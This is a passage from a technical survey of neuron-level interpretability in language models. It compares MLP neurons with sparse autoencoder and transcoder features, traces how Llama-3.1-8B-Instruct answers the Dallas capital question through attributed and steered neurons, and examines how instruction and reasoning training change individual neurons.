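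Better separation also made it easier to remove one concept without harming others. The researchers used a unit's activation to estimate the probability p that a text belonged to the target category, then multiplied the activation by 1 − p. They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target category minus the average drop on the others. For news in Gemma, selectivity was 0.347 with the model's own coordinates and 0.601 with the wider SAE. For encyclopedia categories, it rose from 0.113 to 0.399. When they instead set the selected units to zero, the SAE features did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons.

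In the 8-billion-parameter model, greater selectivity came with a much larger increase in perplexity. For encyclopedia categories, selectivity rose from 0.155 to 0.651, while the perplexity increase grew from 0.13 to 1.5. For parts of speech, the perplexity increase grew from 0.27 to 7.1.

Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream after the last block, so none of these comparisons includes an MLP neuron. On the agreement benchmark, similar coordinates were much less sparse than MLP neurons. Their study is good evidence that SAE features separate labelled concepts better than residual coordinates do, but it doesn't show whether they also do so better than MLP neurons.

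### Neurons and transcoders on the same prompts

Patel and colleagues compared MLP neurons with transcoder features. Their 100 prompts, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", require Gemma-2-2B to identify a state or country before naming its capital. For each prompt, they used the GPT-5 mini procedure described earlier to sort the most influential units into relevant groups, such as "Texas".

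The exemplars for neurons and transcoder features came from the same text collection, with the same number of tokens and the same context length, so that both kinds of unit were treated alike. Each neuron had separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, and the pipeline used the one that matched the sign of the neuron's activation on the prompt.

| Average per prompt | MLP neurons | Transcoder features |
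|---|---|---|
| Influential units examined | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Units placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

Some intermediate steps appeared only among the transcoder features, not among the neurons. These included a group for Vermont on a prompt about Burlington, and groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey on a prompt about Wilmington, Delaware.

The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference. The researchers kept about 150 neurons per prompt so that a similar number of each kind of unit would end up in groups. This added less influential neurons, which may be less relevant to the question, so the share for the 45 most influential neurons alone might have been higher. The researchers had also developed the instructions for describing and grouping units using transcoder features. Even so, a reader of the neuron version must go through more than three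 times as many units to find about the same number of relevant ones, and may still miss Vermont.

Other results are more favourable to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states its main finding in its title. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features in several ways, mostly in Gemma 3 4B, and found that the answer depended on the measure:

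- **Predictions.** A layer reduced to its strongest neurons, with a linear correction, preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did. The researchers trained the correction partly on this measure, which may have helped the neurons.
- **Reconstruction.** The transcoder reproduced the layer's output vector more accurately.
- **Coherence.** The texts that activated a neuron most were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature. With texts from the whole range of activations, the neurons did noticeably worse.
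- **Specific phrases.** The researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none.

They also found that the two kinds of unit overlap. In the later layers of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, about half or more of all feature activations typically came from features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. The transcoders had largely learned to copy these neurons.

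To see which features were reliable, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. When the transcoders had about 32,000 features each, about 9,800 had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. When they had a million features each, only about 22,000 had a match, and slightly under half of those were copies of neurons. It is doubtful that the model itself uses a feature that appears in only one of two otherwise identical training runs. However, a different type of transcoder had many recurring features that did not match neurons, which the researchers did not analyse.

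In another test, they compared how transcoders and the original MLP respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that match neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. The matching features' higher score follows partly from how they are defined, since a feature with nearly the same input and output directions as a neuron will tend to respond like it. But the low score for the rest suggests that they help reproduce the layer's output without following its computation.

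Recombining neurons can still help, as one example shows. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the prompt activated three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron dedicated to red. Transcoder features that mixed two to four neurons isolated the colour more cleanly. Gurnee and colleagues had seen the same pattern with "social security", where three ambiguous neurons together identified the phrase.

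### Groups of neurons

If a concept corresponds to a particular combination of neurons, researchers can look for such combinations directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did so with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They recorded a layer's neuron activations on many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as

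A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z defines a group of neurons by giving every neuron a weight, and the method sets all but the largest weights to zero. Each column of Y gives the strength of every group at one token. These strengths can't be negative, so groups can only be added together. The weights in Z can be positive or negative, which suits gated neurons.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and two groups, with weights of (2, 1, 0) for Monday and (2, 0, 1) for Tuesday. If the Monday group has strength 3 on a token, the activations are (6, 3, 0). If the Tuesday group has strength 1, they are (2, 0, 1). The first neuron is active for both days, so only the other two distinguish them. The method has to recover both the groups and their strengths from the activations.

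Each group consists of specific neurons in the model, unlike the units of an SAE trained on the residual stream. The matrix Y also records which tokens activated each group, and these tokens serve as examples for describing it.

Shafran and colleagues tested the method on several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both base models. GPT-4o-mini described each group, and more than 75% of the groups responded more to sentences that matched their description than to neutral ones. The groups performed about as well as, or better than, features from public SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

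To test causal effects, the researchers amplified each group while the model continued the phrase "I think that". They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations each, and GPT-4o-mini rated the 112 texts for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept. Each group's score came from its best combination of strength and sign. Groups scored higher than SAE features in every layer tested, and they often matched or exceeded a supervised method that uses example sentences to find a direction for a chosen concept.

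The comparison with public SAEs is uneven because the researchers used all 100 groups from a layer but drew 100 SAE features at random from a much larger dictionary. A hundred groups probably capture broad, common patterns, which may be easier to express in a short text than narrow features. The groups also did better than an SAE with the same number of units trained on the same data, which is a fairer comparison.

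Groups can share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues identified a core of neurons common to the groups for all seven days of the week, as well as neurons exclusive to each day. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Thursday raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the scores of the other days by between −1.7 and +0.6. Amplifying those exclusive to Tuesday raised the score of "Tuesday" by only 0.5, but lowered the scores of the other days by 2.2 to 3.3.

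Describing one core neuron alone as "days of the week" might therefore be correct, yet fail to explain why the model chose Thursday. The same structure offers another interpretation of feature splitting. When a wider SAE replaces a feature for weekdays with a separate feature for each day, it may be following a hierarchy that already exists among the neurons.

The method has so far worked on a small scale. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 groups per layer, whereas one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and public dictionaries have tens of thousands of features. With so few groups, rare features, such as one for a particular two-word phrase, are unlikely to get a group of their own. Transcoders had their clearest advantage over neurons on these rare features.

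## Tracing a chat model's answer through its neurons

A description of a neuron summarises its behaviour across many texts, but it doesn't show whether the neuron mattered for a particular answer. To find out, Arora and colleagues traced single answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct back to the neurons that contributed to them. Their main example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could get from Dallas to Texas, which the question doesn't name, and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

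The researchers left the system message empty and began the assistant's reply with "Answer:", so the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When Arora and colleagues later ran the same prompt again, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. The runners-up were "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas", each at about 2% or less.

### How attribution picks 257 neurons

Attribution needs a single number to explain. Arora and colleagues used m, the sum of the scores of the five most likely next tokens. Each neuron then has an attribution score:

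attribution score = a × gradient of m with respect to a

Here a is the neuron's activation, and the gradient comes from RelP, the method that worked best on the agreement benchmark. There was no paired question about another city, so the score estimates how much m would fall if the activation went to zero. The researchers kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of m, or at least 0.5 if the five token scores add up to 100.

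For the Dallas question, 257 neurons, or about one in 1,800, passed the threshold of 0.5%, so their contributions add up to more than 128%. The total can exceed 100% because a signal that passes through neurons in several layers counts towards the score of each of them.

The choice of m also affects which neurons pass. A neuron that adds 1 to each of the five scores contributes 5 to m, even though it doesn't help the model choose between Austin and Texas. A neuron that adds 1 to "Austin" and subtracts 1 from "Texas" directly affects that choice but contributes nothing to m. The 257 neurons therefore support the leading candidates in general, and some neurons that determine the choice between them could be missing.

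The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand, including L23/N306 and L2/N4786. These neurons are always active and appeared in the circuits for every task, at many token positions. Leaving them out makes a circuit easier to read, but the model's answer may still depend on them.

### Twenty-three neurons in six groups

Arora and colleagues looked up the 257 neurons in Choi and colleagues' database, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. The notes in brackets are theirs.

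| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | L0/N12136− (mainly Houston), L5/N8659+ (various places in Texas) |
| Texas | L6/N10965−, L21/N3093+ |
| State | L0/N9296− (English only), L2/N5246+ (several languages), L4/N604− (broader meanings), L19/N4478+ (statehood), L21/N5790−, L21/N12118− |
| Capital | L3/N14335− (English only), L4/N13489− (several languages), L13/N4038+, L16/N13326−, L19/N2520− (Washington, D.C.), L20/N3520+ |
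| Say a capital | L17/N3663+, L21/N4924−, L23/N2709−, L23/N8079− |
| Say Austin | L30/N8371+ (words ending in "un"), L31/N4876+, L31/N6705+ |

The neurons' layers fit a two-step route. The Dallas neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the neurons for naming a capital are in layers 17 to 23, and the neurons for naming Austin are in the last two layers. Thirteen of the 23 neurons contribute through their negative activations, which a database of only positive activations would not have described.

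The group names reflect what the researchers think the neurons do on this prompt, which can be narrower than what the same neurons respond to elsewhere. For example, neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un". The diagram of six groups also leaves out about nine tenths of the neurons that attribution found. These other 234 neurons met the same 0.5% threshold but had less helpful descriptions.

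### The same route in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The six groups match those Anthropic had found in its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how that model completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They replaced its MLP neurons with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million learned features and grouped the influential features by hand. One path ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut bypassed Texas.

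Arora and colleagues knew Anthropic's categories when they chose their 23 neurons from 257, so a search for neurons related to Texas, states and capitals was likely to find some. This makes the match weaker evidence than it seems, although they call it striking because both the model and the units are different. The match does show that such neurons exist among the high-scoring ones, so a trained dictionary isn't necessary to find them.

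Both studies treat the attention weights as constants, so neither explains what determines which earlier tokens the model draws on when it composes the answer. The research group OpenMOSS has since extended Anthropic's method to include attention, and Neuronpedia can now generate graphs of this kind, including one for the Dallas question.

### Steering the groups

Attribution scores are estimates, so the next step was to change the activations and see what happened to the answer. To steer a neuron, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by a number α. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −4:

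| α | Activation | Effect on the neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 | Doubled |
| 1 | −4 | Unchanged |
| 0 | 0 | Removed |
| −1 | 4 | Reversed |
| −4 | 16 | Reversed and four times as large |

For each group, the researchers selected one value of α between −4 and 4 and reported the most likely next tokens. The top answer changed for every group except "state", in ways that matched the groups' supposed roles. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named state capitals, but of other states.

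This result is hard to explain if the Texas neurons merely respond to place names. The model lost the information about which state was involved but still processed the question as a request for a capital, as one would expect if separate neurons handle the two parts of the task. The "state" group may have failed because its neurons simply register that the question is about a state, which may be redundant once the model has got from Dallas to Texas. Other neurons could also take over the same function.

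Being free to choose α from −4 to 4 weakens the test, because it gives many chances to find a setting that produces the expected answer. A reader can't tell from one reported setting how many others would have failed. Negative values also reverse a neuron's contribution instead of just removing it. At α = −4, the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction with four times its original strength, which it may never do on ordinary text. A useful control would steer random groups of the same size, drawn from the other 234 neurons, over the same range.

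The test also measures only the final answer, so attribution is still the only evidence for the link from the Dallas neurons to the Texas neurons. Lindsey and colleagues checked this link in Claude and found that inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test is more demanding than suppression because only one answer counts as a success. They had fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects. But they chose the example because it worked, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

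### Steering L23/N8079−

L23/N8079− had the highest attribution score of the "say a capital" neurons. Arora and colleagues steered it alone on all 50 of their questions, which include the Dallas question and share its form. They varied α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. For most questions, steering this neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

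This is the best evidence in the study that a single neuron in a chat model can have a recognisable role. The researchers used the same nine settings for every question, none of them reversed the neuron's sign, and the effect recurred across states. The mistaken answer "Texas" also suggests that the model had completed the first step, from the city to the state, and that the change disrupted the second.

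L23/N8079− seems to push the model towards naming a capital once the candidates are available. It could do so by promoting capitals, suppressing states or both, and the change in the top answer doesn't show which. The result doesn't mean that the neuron stores the capitals or looks them up. One activation can't specify whether the answer is "Austin" or "Sacramento", so other neurons must supply the particular name.

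The test also provides little evidence about the neuron's description, which covers only its trigger, the word "is" in statements of state capitals. The researchers inferred the neuron's role. The description is consistent with the neuron's effect, since such statements usually name the capital straight after "is". The 50 questions can't show what the neuron does in text unrelated to capitals.

Not every task has such a neuron. The researchers also asked the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found neurons for particular languages, for meanings such as "hot", and for dimensions such as temperature, but none that represented the idea of an opposite in every case.

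### Attribution profiles and distant tokens

Reading hundreds of descriptions for every answer is slow, and the selection depends on the reader. In April 2026, Arora and colleagues introduced ADAG (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs) to automate this work. ADAG finds influential neurons the same way as before, but describes what they do on the prompts under study instead of relying on the database.

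For each neuron and prompt, it computes an attribution profile with two parts:

- **Input attribution.** For every token in the prompt, an estimate of how much that token contributed to the neuron's activation.
- **Output contribution.** For each of the five most likely next tokens, an estimate of how much the neuron raised or lowered its score.

The input part is necessary because a neuron's activation can depend on words far from the token where it is active. The preceding eight tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, and they explain less and less in deeper ones. The researchers measured this on web excerpts of up to 128 tokens, excluding the marker at the beginning of the text, which received most of the attribution in later layers. They suspect this happens because attention heads use the marker as a default target.

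Even first-layer neurons can depend on the surrounding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports several such neurons in GPT-2 Small, a much older base model, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A short phrase around the active token might not reveal that distinction.

Neurons can also affect predictions made at later positions in the text. For each predicted token in 100 web documents, the researchers found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the prediction. In layer 0, more than half of these neurons were at an earlier position than the one where the model made its prediction. A vocabulary projection would not show this, because it assumes that a neuron acts directly on the next token.

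When descriptions are based on short excerpts, the explainer has to guess which earlier words mattered, and those words may not even be in the excerpt. Choi and colleagues used 65 tokens of web text after a fixed opening, so none of their web exemplars could show a neuron's dependence on something 200 tokens earlier. Its strongest activations there would have some other trigger, and a description could fit them well but miss what the neuron does in a long conversation. ADAG's own measurements stop at 128 tokens, so they couldn't show this dependence either.

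The input attributions also miss some of a word's influence. Because the method holds attention weights constant, it credits a word for the information the word supplies but not for directing attention to another word. In the Dallas question, "containing" might help the model attend to the right city but get no credit for it.

### Grouping neurons by what they do

ADAG groups neurons whose profiles are similar. For each prompt, it computes the cosine similarity A between the two neurons' input attributions and the similarity C between their output contributions. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two as

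similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

Two neurons with A = 0.9 and C = 0.9 have a similarity of 0.9. If C is only 0.1, the similarity falls to 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If one neuron promotes Austin and the other suppresses it, C is likely to be negative, which makes the similarity zero even if both respond to "Dallas". This keeps neurons with opposite effects in separate groups, so their effects don't cancel out when a researcher steers a whole group. ADAG averages each pair's similarity over all prompts in which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into as many groups as the researchers choose.

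With 64 groups for the capitals questions, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every candidate answer, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. However, the groups were not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and distinct, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

### Scores against a human expert

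Each group gets two descriptions, one of the tokens that activate it and one of the answers it promotes or suppresses. For the inputs, ADAG uses the trained explainer and simulator from Transluce, but the brackets now mark the tokens that caused the activation. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the description and, in a separate step, predicts the group's effect on each candidate answer. Each description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, as in the original explainer and simulator method.

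The researchers compared the explainer's descriptions with an expert's on eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer, and the same simulators scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Inputs, ADAG | Inputs, human | Outputs, ADAG | Outputs, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
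| Capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| Location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| State | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| Say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| Say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| **Mean** | **0.774** | **0.779** | **0.812** | **0.648** |

ADAG and the expert were about equal on inputs, each ahead on four groups. ADAG was ahead on outputs for seven groups and tied on the eighth. But its descriptions were the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score shown in the table. For outputs, the model that wrote the descriptions also made the predictions, so it may have been better at using its own wording than the expert's. The comparison supports the claim that ADAG can replace a person for this step, but not the claim that it describes outputs better than the expert.

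The narrower task also partly explains why these scores are higher than typical scores for single neurons. A description of a group has to predict the group's behaviour only on questions about state capitals, not on all the text a chat model might see.

Some of the full descriptions are hard to read. The input description for the group that ADAG labels "Dallas Texas" lists Dallas, "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples of locations. The short labels, which Claude Opus 4.6 writes from the two descriptions, can also vary. The paper includes two lists of labels for the 64 groups, and group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other.

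### Removing the automatic groups

The researchers then set each group's activations to zero on three of the questions, which avoids having to choose a different strength for each group. The table shows the most likely answers when each of four groups is removed separately. The first row gives approximate values for the intact model, based partly on groups whose removal had almost no effect.

| Group removed | Correct answer Austin | Correct answer Sacramento | Correct answer Atlanta |
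|---|---|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% | Sacramento 94% | Georgia 63%, Atlanta 34% |
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |
| State name bias | Austin 94.1% | Sacramento 74.2%, Los 14.6% | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Not direct capital answers | Austin 95.3% | Sacramento 94.1% | Georgia 80.9%, Atlanta 15.9% |

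The "capital city first token" group had the same effect on all three questions, which supports the earlier finding for L23/N8079−. Of the 25 groups tested on the Dallas question, it was the only one whose removal changed the top answer. Removing "Dallas Texas" made the model's answer much less certain, and "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" gained most, but Austin remained the top answer. In the earlier study, five of six groups changed the answer when the researchers could choose the steering strength. The two studies tested different groups, but the difference in results suggests that some of the earlier success depended on strong steering.

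Whether the top answer changes also depends on how large its lead was. "Austin" is about 60 times as probable as "Texas", so the logit for "Texas" would have to rise by about 4.1 (the natural logarithm of 60) relative to the logit for "Austin" to overtake it. On the third question, the intact model already seems to prefer "Georgia", the wrong answer. Removing the "state name bias" group corrected that answer but made the model less accurate on the California question.

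In the last row, removing a group labeled as suppressing capitals cut the probability of "Atlanta" by about half, although the label suggests it should rise. The group's full description says that it also suppresses state names. If removing the group raised the score of "Georgia" more than that of "Atlanta", the probability of "Atlanta" would fall even though the description was correct. Knowing which scores a group raises or lowers is therefore not enough to predict the answer, which depends on the differences between those scores.

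### Addition

Arithmetic lets researchers check a neuron's role against an exact rule. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each neuron and digit, they computed the AUROC, which here is the chance that the neuron's attribution score is higher on a random problem whose answer ends in that digit than on one whose answer doesn't. They found at least one neuron with an AUROC above 0.9 for each of the ten digits.

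| Neuron | Role in addition | AUROC | Database description, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| L21/N10677− | Answers ending in 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| L28/N10436− | Answers ending in 7 | 0.990 | Years such as 2017 or 1797, in texts about US presidents |
| L24/N8034+ | Answers with 6 as the tens digit | 0.882 | Historical context, notably Lyndon B. Johnson |

As a check, the researchers repeated the search for remainders after division by numbers from 2 to 9. They found one neuron that distinguished odd from even answers and one that had a negative effect on the output when the answer was not a multiple of 5, but none for 3, 7 or 9. These two neurons also track the last digit, since 2 and 5 divide 10. The lack of neurons for 3, 7 and 9 makes it less likely that the search was finding patterns by chance.

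The descriptions give little idea of these roles. Some contain a clue. Both examples for L28/N10436− end in 7, and Johnson was president in the 1960s. But nobody would infer from the description "and" that a neuron helps with sums ending in 1. That description may still be right about the neuron's strongest activations on ordinary text, but attribution on a specific task reveals a function that those exemplars don't show.

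Arora and colleagues later applied ADAG to the same additions and sorted the neurons into 256 groups. For 18 + 24, they tried removing and doubling each group in the circuit, but the top answer was always 42. For most groups, removal left 42 with a probability of about 92% and gave almost all the rest to 18, the first number in the question. Removing a group labelled "correct even operand sums" lowered 42 to 81.2% and raised 41 and 43 from near zero to 2.8% and 1.5%. This slight shift toward odd answers fits the label, but a test that recorded only the top answer would have missed it.

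## What instruction tuning changes in neurons

Arora and colleagues found their circuit for singular and plural verbs in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, then looked up its neurons in a database of descriptions written for the instruction-tuned model. This lookup is valid only if a neuron such as L19/N12056 does much the same thing in both models.

### Why the numbering carries over

Instruction tuning adjusts the base model's weights in many small steps, so the three weight vectors of L19/N12056 in the chat model are the base model's vectors for that neuron plus the sum of those adjustments. Training never shuffles neurons, though shuffling them would leave the model's answers unchanged, and small adjustments are very unlikely to turn one neuron's weights into another's. A neuron's polarity should also carry over from the base model, since flipping it would mean reversing both the second input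 vector and the output vector. Models that start from different random weights have no such link between their neurons.

This argument shows only that a neuron keeps its number during tuning. Pretraining also adjusts weights in small steps, yet L19/N12056 in the finished base model began with random weights and no meaning. Whether a neuron keeps its meaning depends on how much tuning changes it. Researchers have measured this in several ways, and their results seem to disagree.

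### Top tokens of the weights

Davies compared the vocabulary projection of w_up, the second input vector, for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with that of the same neuron in the Instruct version. The top token was the same for 75.4% of them. Very few would match by chance, since the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens.

The "dog" neuron was among those that kept their top token. Davies lists it as neuron 1,442 in layer 26, but seems to count layers from one, which would make it layer 25 when counting from zero. The neuron also had a similar effect in the base and chat models. Given "My favourite animal is", the base model assigned "dog" a probability of over 0.9 when Davies held the neuron at strongly positive values, and almost zero at strongly negative ones. As described earlier, holding the same neuron at a high value made the chat model talk about dogs. Davies chose this neuron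 because its meaning was unusually clear, so other neurons may not behave the same way.

The other 24.6%, about 113,000 neurons, did not necessarily change their function. If a neuron's scores for "dog" and "puppy" are 2.01 and 2.00, a shift of 0.02 can reverse their order. Neurons without a clear top token are especially prone to such changes, because many tokens have nearly equal scores. A neuron can also keep its top token while the rest of its list changes. The comparison covers only one of the neuron's three vectors, so it misses changes to the gate and output vectors.

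### Importance rankings through training

A neuron's importance depends on its activations as well as its weights. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tracked importance from pretraining through several stages of post-training. For a neuron with activation a(t) at token t, in an expert to which the router gives the weight p(t), they computed

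importance = √( Σ (p(t) × a(t))² ) × |w_down|

The sum covers all tokens in a sample of text, and |w_down| is the length of the output vector. Multiplying the activation by this length makes the score independent of the neuron's arbitrary scale.

The researchers ranked all the neurons in a layer by importance and compared the rankings from successive versions of a model on the same text. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

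| Versions compared | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| First and last pretraining checkpoints | 0.34 (OLMoE) | 0.45 (OpenMoE) |
| Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints | 0.94 (OLMoE) | 0.84 (OpenMoE) |
| Base model and supervised tuning | 0.97 (OLMoE) | 0.85 (Instella) |
| Later steps of post-training | above 0.99 (OLMoE) | above 0.99 (Instella) |

Except in the first row, these values are medians over layers, types of text and pairs of versions. The first row confirms that a neuron that keeps its number does not necessarily keep its role. Pretraining thoroughly reordered the neurons, while post-training mostly preserved their order.

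Supervised tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, caused most of the change after pretraining. In Instella it changed the ranking more than either of the two preceding steps between released versions (mean correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.92 and 0.93). The later steps, which included training on preferences between replies, changed little. The remaining changes in Instella were hardly consistent across text samples (correlations of 0.15 and 0.18), so they don't look like a systematic reorganisation.

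These are mixture-of-experts models, in which a neuron's importance depends partly on the router, so the result may not apply to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where every neuron processes every token. The figures for the two models (0.97 and 0.85) also differ too much for a single figure to describe supervised tuning in general.

### Which neurons are active on an instruction

Other researchers have compared lists of active neurons, and these look much less stable. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, used 1,200 instructions in six categories, such as code, mathematics and summarisation. For each instruction they computed the fraction of tokens on which a neuron's gate value was above zero, and called the neurons with the highest fractions "instruction-specific". They then compared the lists for the same instruction before and after tuning, using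 the Jaccard similarity:

J = neurons on both lists / neurons on at least one list

| Models, before and after tuning | Jaccard similarity, range over six categories |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.56–0.62 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.51–0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38–0.43 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 0.44–0.59 |

When two lists of equal length partly overlap, their Jaccard similarity is lower than the fraction of neurons they share. Two lists of 100 neurons that share 75 have a similarity of 75/125, or 0.6. Values of 0.38 to 0.62 therefore mean that about 55% to 77% of the neurons stayed on the list.

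Zhang and colleagues interpret the differences as a significant change in activation patterns, in which tuning refines existing neurons and recruits new ones. However, their method is sensitive to very small changes. Some instructions are only about ten tokens long, such as "Who was the first female presenter of Blue Peter?", so for these a neuron's fraction changes in steps of about 0.1. A gate reading that shifts from −0.01 to 0.01 on one token can cause one such step, although the neuron's output barely changes. The lists also grew after tuning in Llama-2-7B, mostly in the early and late layers, and growth alone lowers the similarity. For example, a list that grows from 100 neurons to 160 without losing any has a similarity of 0.625.

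The list of a model's most important neurons also changes with the text sample, even when the model stays the same. Zhou and colleagues listed the most important 6.25% of neurons for two samples of text from the same domain, such as medicine or code. In six mixture-of-experts models, the two lists shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, or a Jaccard similarity of about 0.41 to 0.59. Tuning therefore changed Zhang and colleagues' lists roughly as much as a new text sample changes such a list in a fixed model, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies define their lists differently. Sampling can't explain the changes after tuning, because Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same instructions.

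In the Qwen model, tuning changed the use of experts much less than it changed the lists of neurons. How often the router selected each expert before tuning correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 with how often it did so afterward.

### Late layers and instruction-like text

How much tuning seems to change a model also depends on the text used to test it. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), Wolfram and Schein recorded the residual stream after every layer, at the last token of each text. At each layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar vectors for each text. They counted two layers as similar if their lists were mostly the same.

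On web text, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched well at every depth. On prompts from an instruction-following test, the later layers matched much less well. Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may perform the functions that tuning targets, while early layers parse the input in ways that both models need. They also say the developers may have trained only the later layers.

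The choice of the last token may contribute to the difference. At the end of an instruction, a chat model begins its reply, while a base model may continue the instruction. At the end of a news excerpt, both models continue the article. A database of neuron descriptions based mostly on web text could therefore transfer well between the two models but miss the changes that matter in conversation.

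However, this method can't test whether indices keep their meaning, because shuffling the coordinates of every vector in one model in the same way would leave all the lists of neighbours unchanged.

### Labels before and after reasoning training

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied a later kind of training, which teaches a model to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained from it. They used GPT-5-mini to categorise each neuron from its strongest exemplars and top tokens. It classified about 3% of the neurons in each model as specific to reasoning behaviour, such as expressing doubt or checking an earlier step.

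The equal percentages suggest that reasoning training did not create a large new population of neurons devoted to such behaviour. However, the 3% with this label could be entirely different neurons in each model.

The MLP layers still had to change for the model to reason at length. When the researchers put the base model's MLPs into the reasoning model, its most likely next token changed 28.5% of the time, and it showed little sign of long reasoning. They then added a small transcoder beside each base MLP, trained to supply only what that MLP lacked. This reduced the rate to 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active features per token, and to 9.2% with about 10. An ordinary transcoder, which has to reproduce the whole MLP, typically needs 20 to 200 active features per token.

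For example, Hu and colleagues traced the model's tendency to write "Wait" and reconsider to about 5,600 of the 229,000 added features. Some of these promoted words of hesitation, and others were active only on the chat template's formatting markers. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. Adding either group alone to the model with base MLPs had little effect, but adding both restored the full frequency. The features also drew mainly on information from the base model's own layers. A small addition to the MLPs can therefore produce a noticeable new behaviour while most of the underlying computation stays the same.

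### Stable rankings, different lists

The studies of weights, rankings and active lists don't contradict one another. Take a layer of 20 neurons and suppose that tuning changes the importance of five of them, on text about one task, as follows:

| Neuron | Importance before | Rank before | Importance after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 1 | 6.1 | 1 |
| B | 5.2 | 2 | 4.9 | 4 |
| C | 5.1 | 3 | 4.8 | 5 |
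| D | 5.0 | 4 | 5.2 | 2 |
| E | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 3 |

The three most important neurons are A, B and C before instruction tuning and A, D and E afterwards. These lists share only one neuron, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.2, even though no neuron's importance changes by more than 6% and the correlation between the rankings before and after tuning is 0.988. The other 15 neurons have an importance below 4.5, which doesn't change with tuning.

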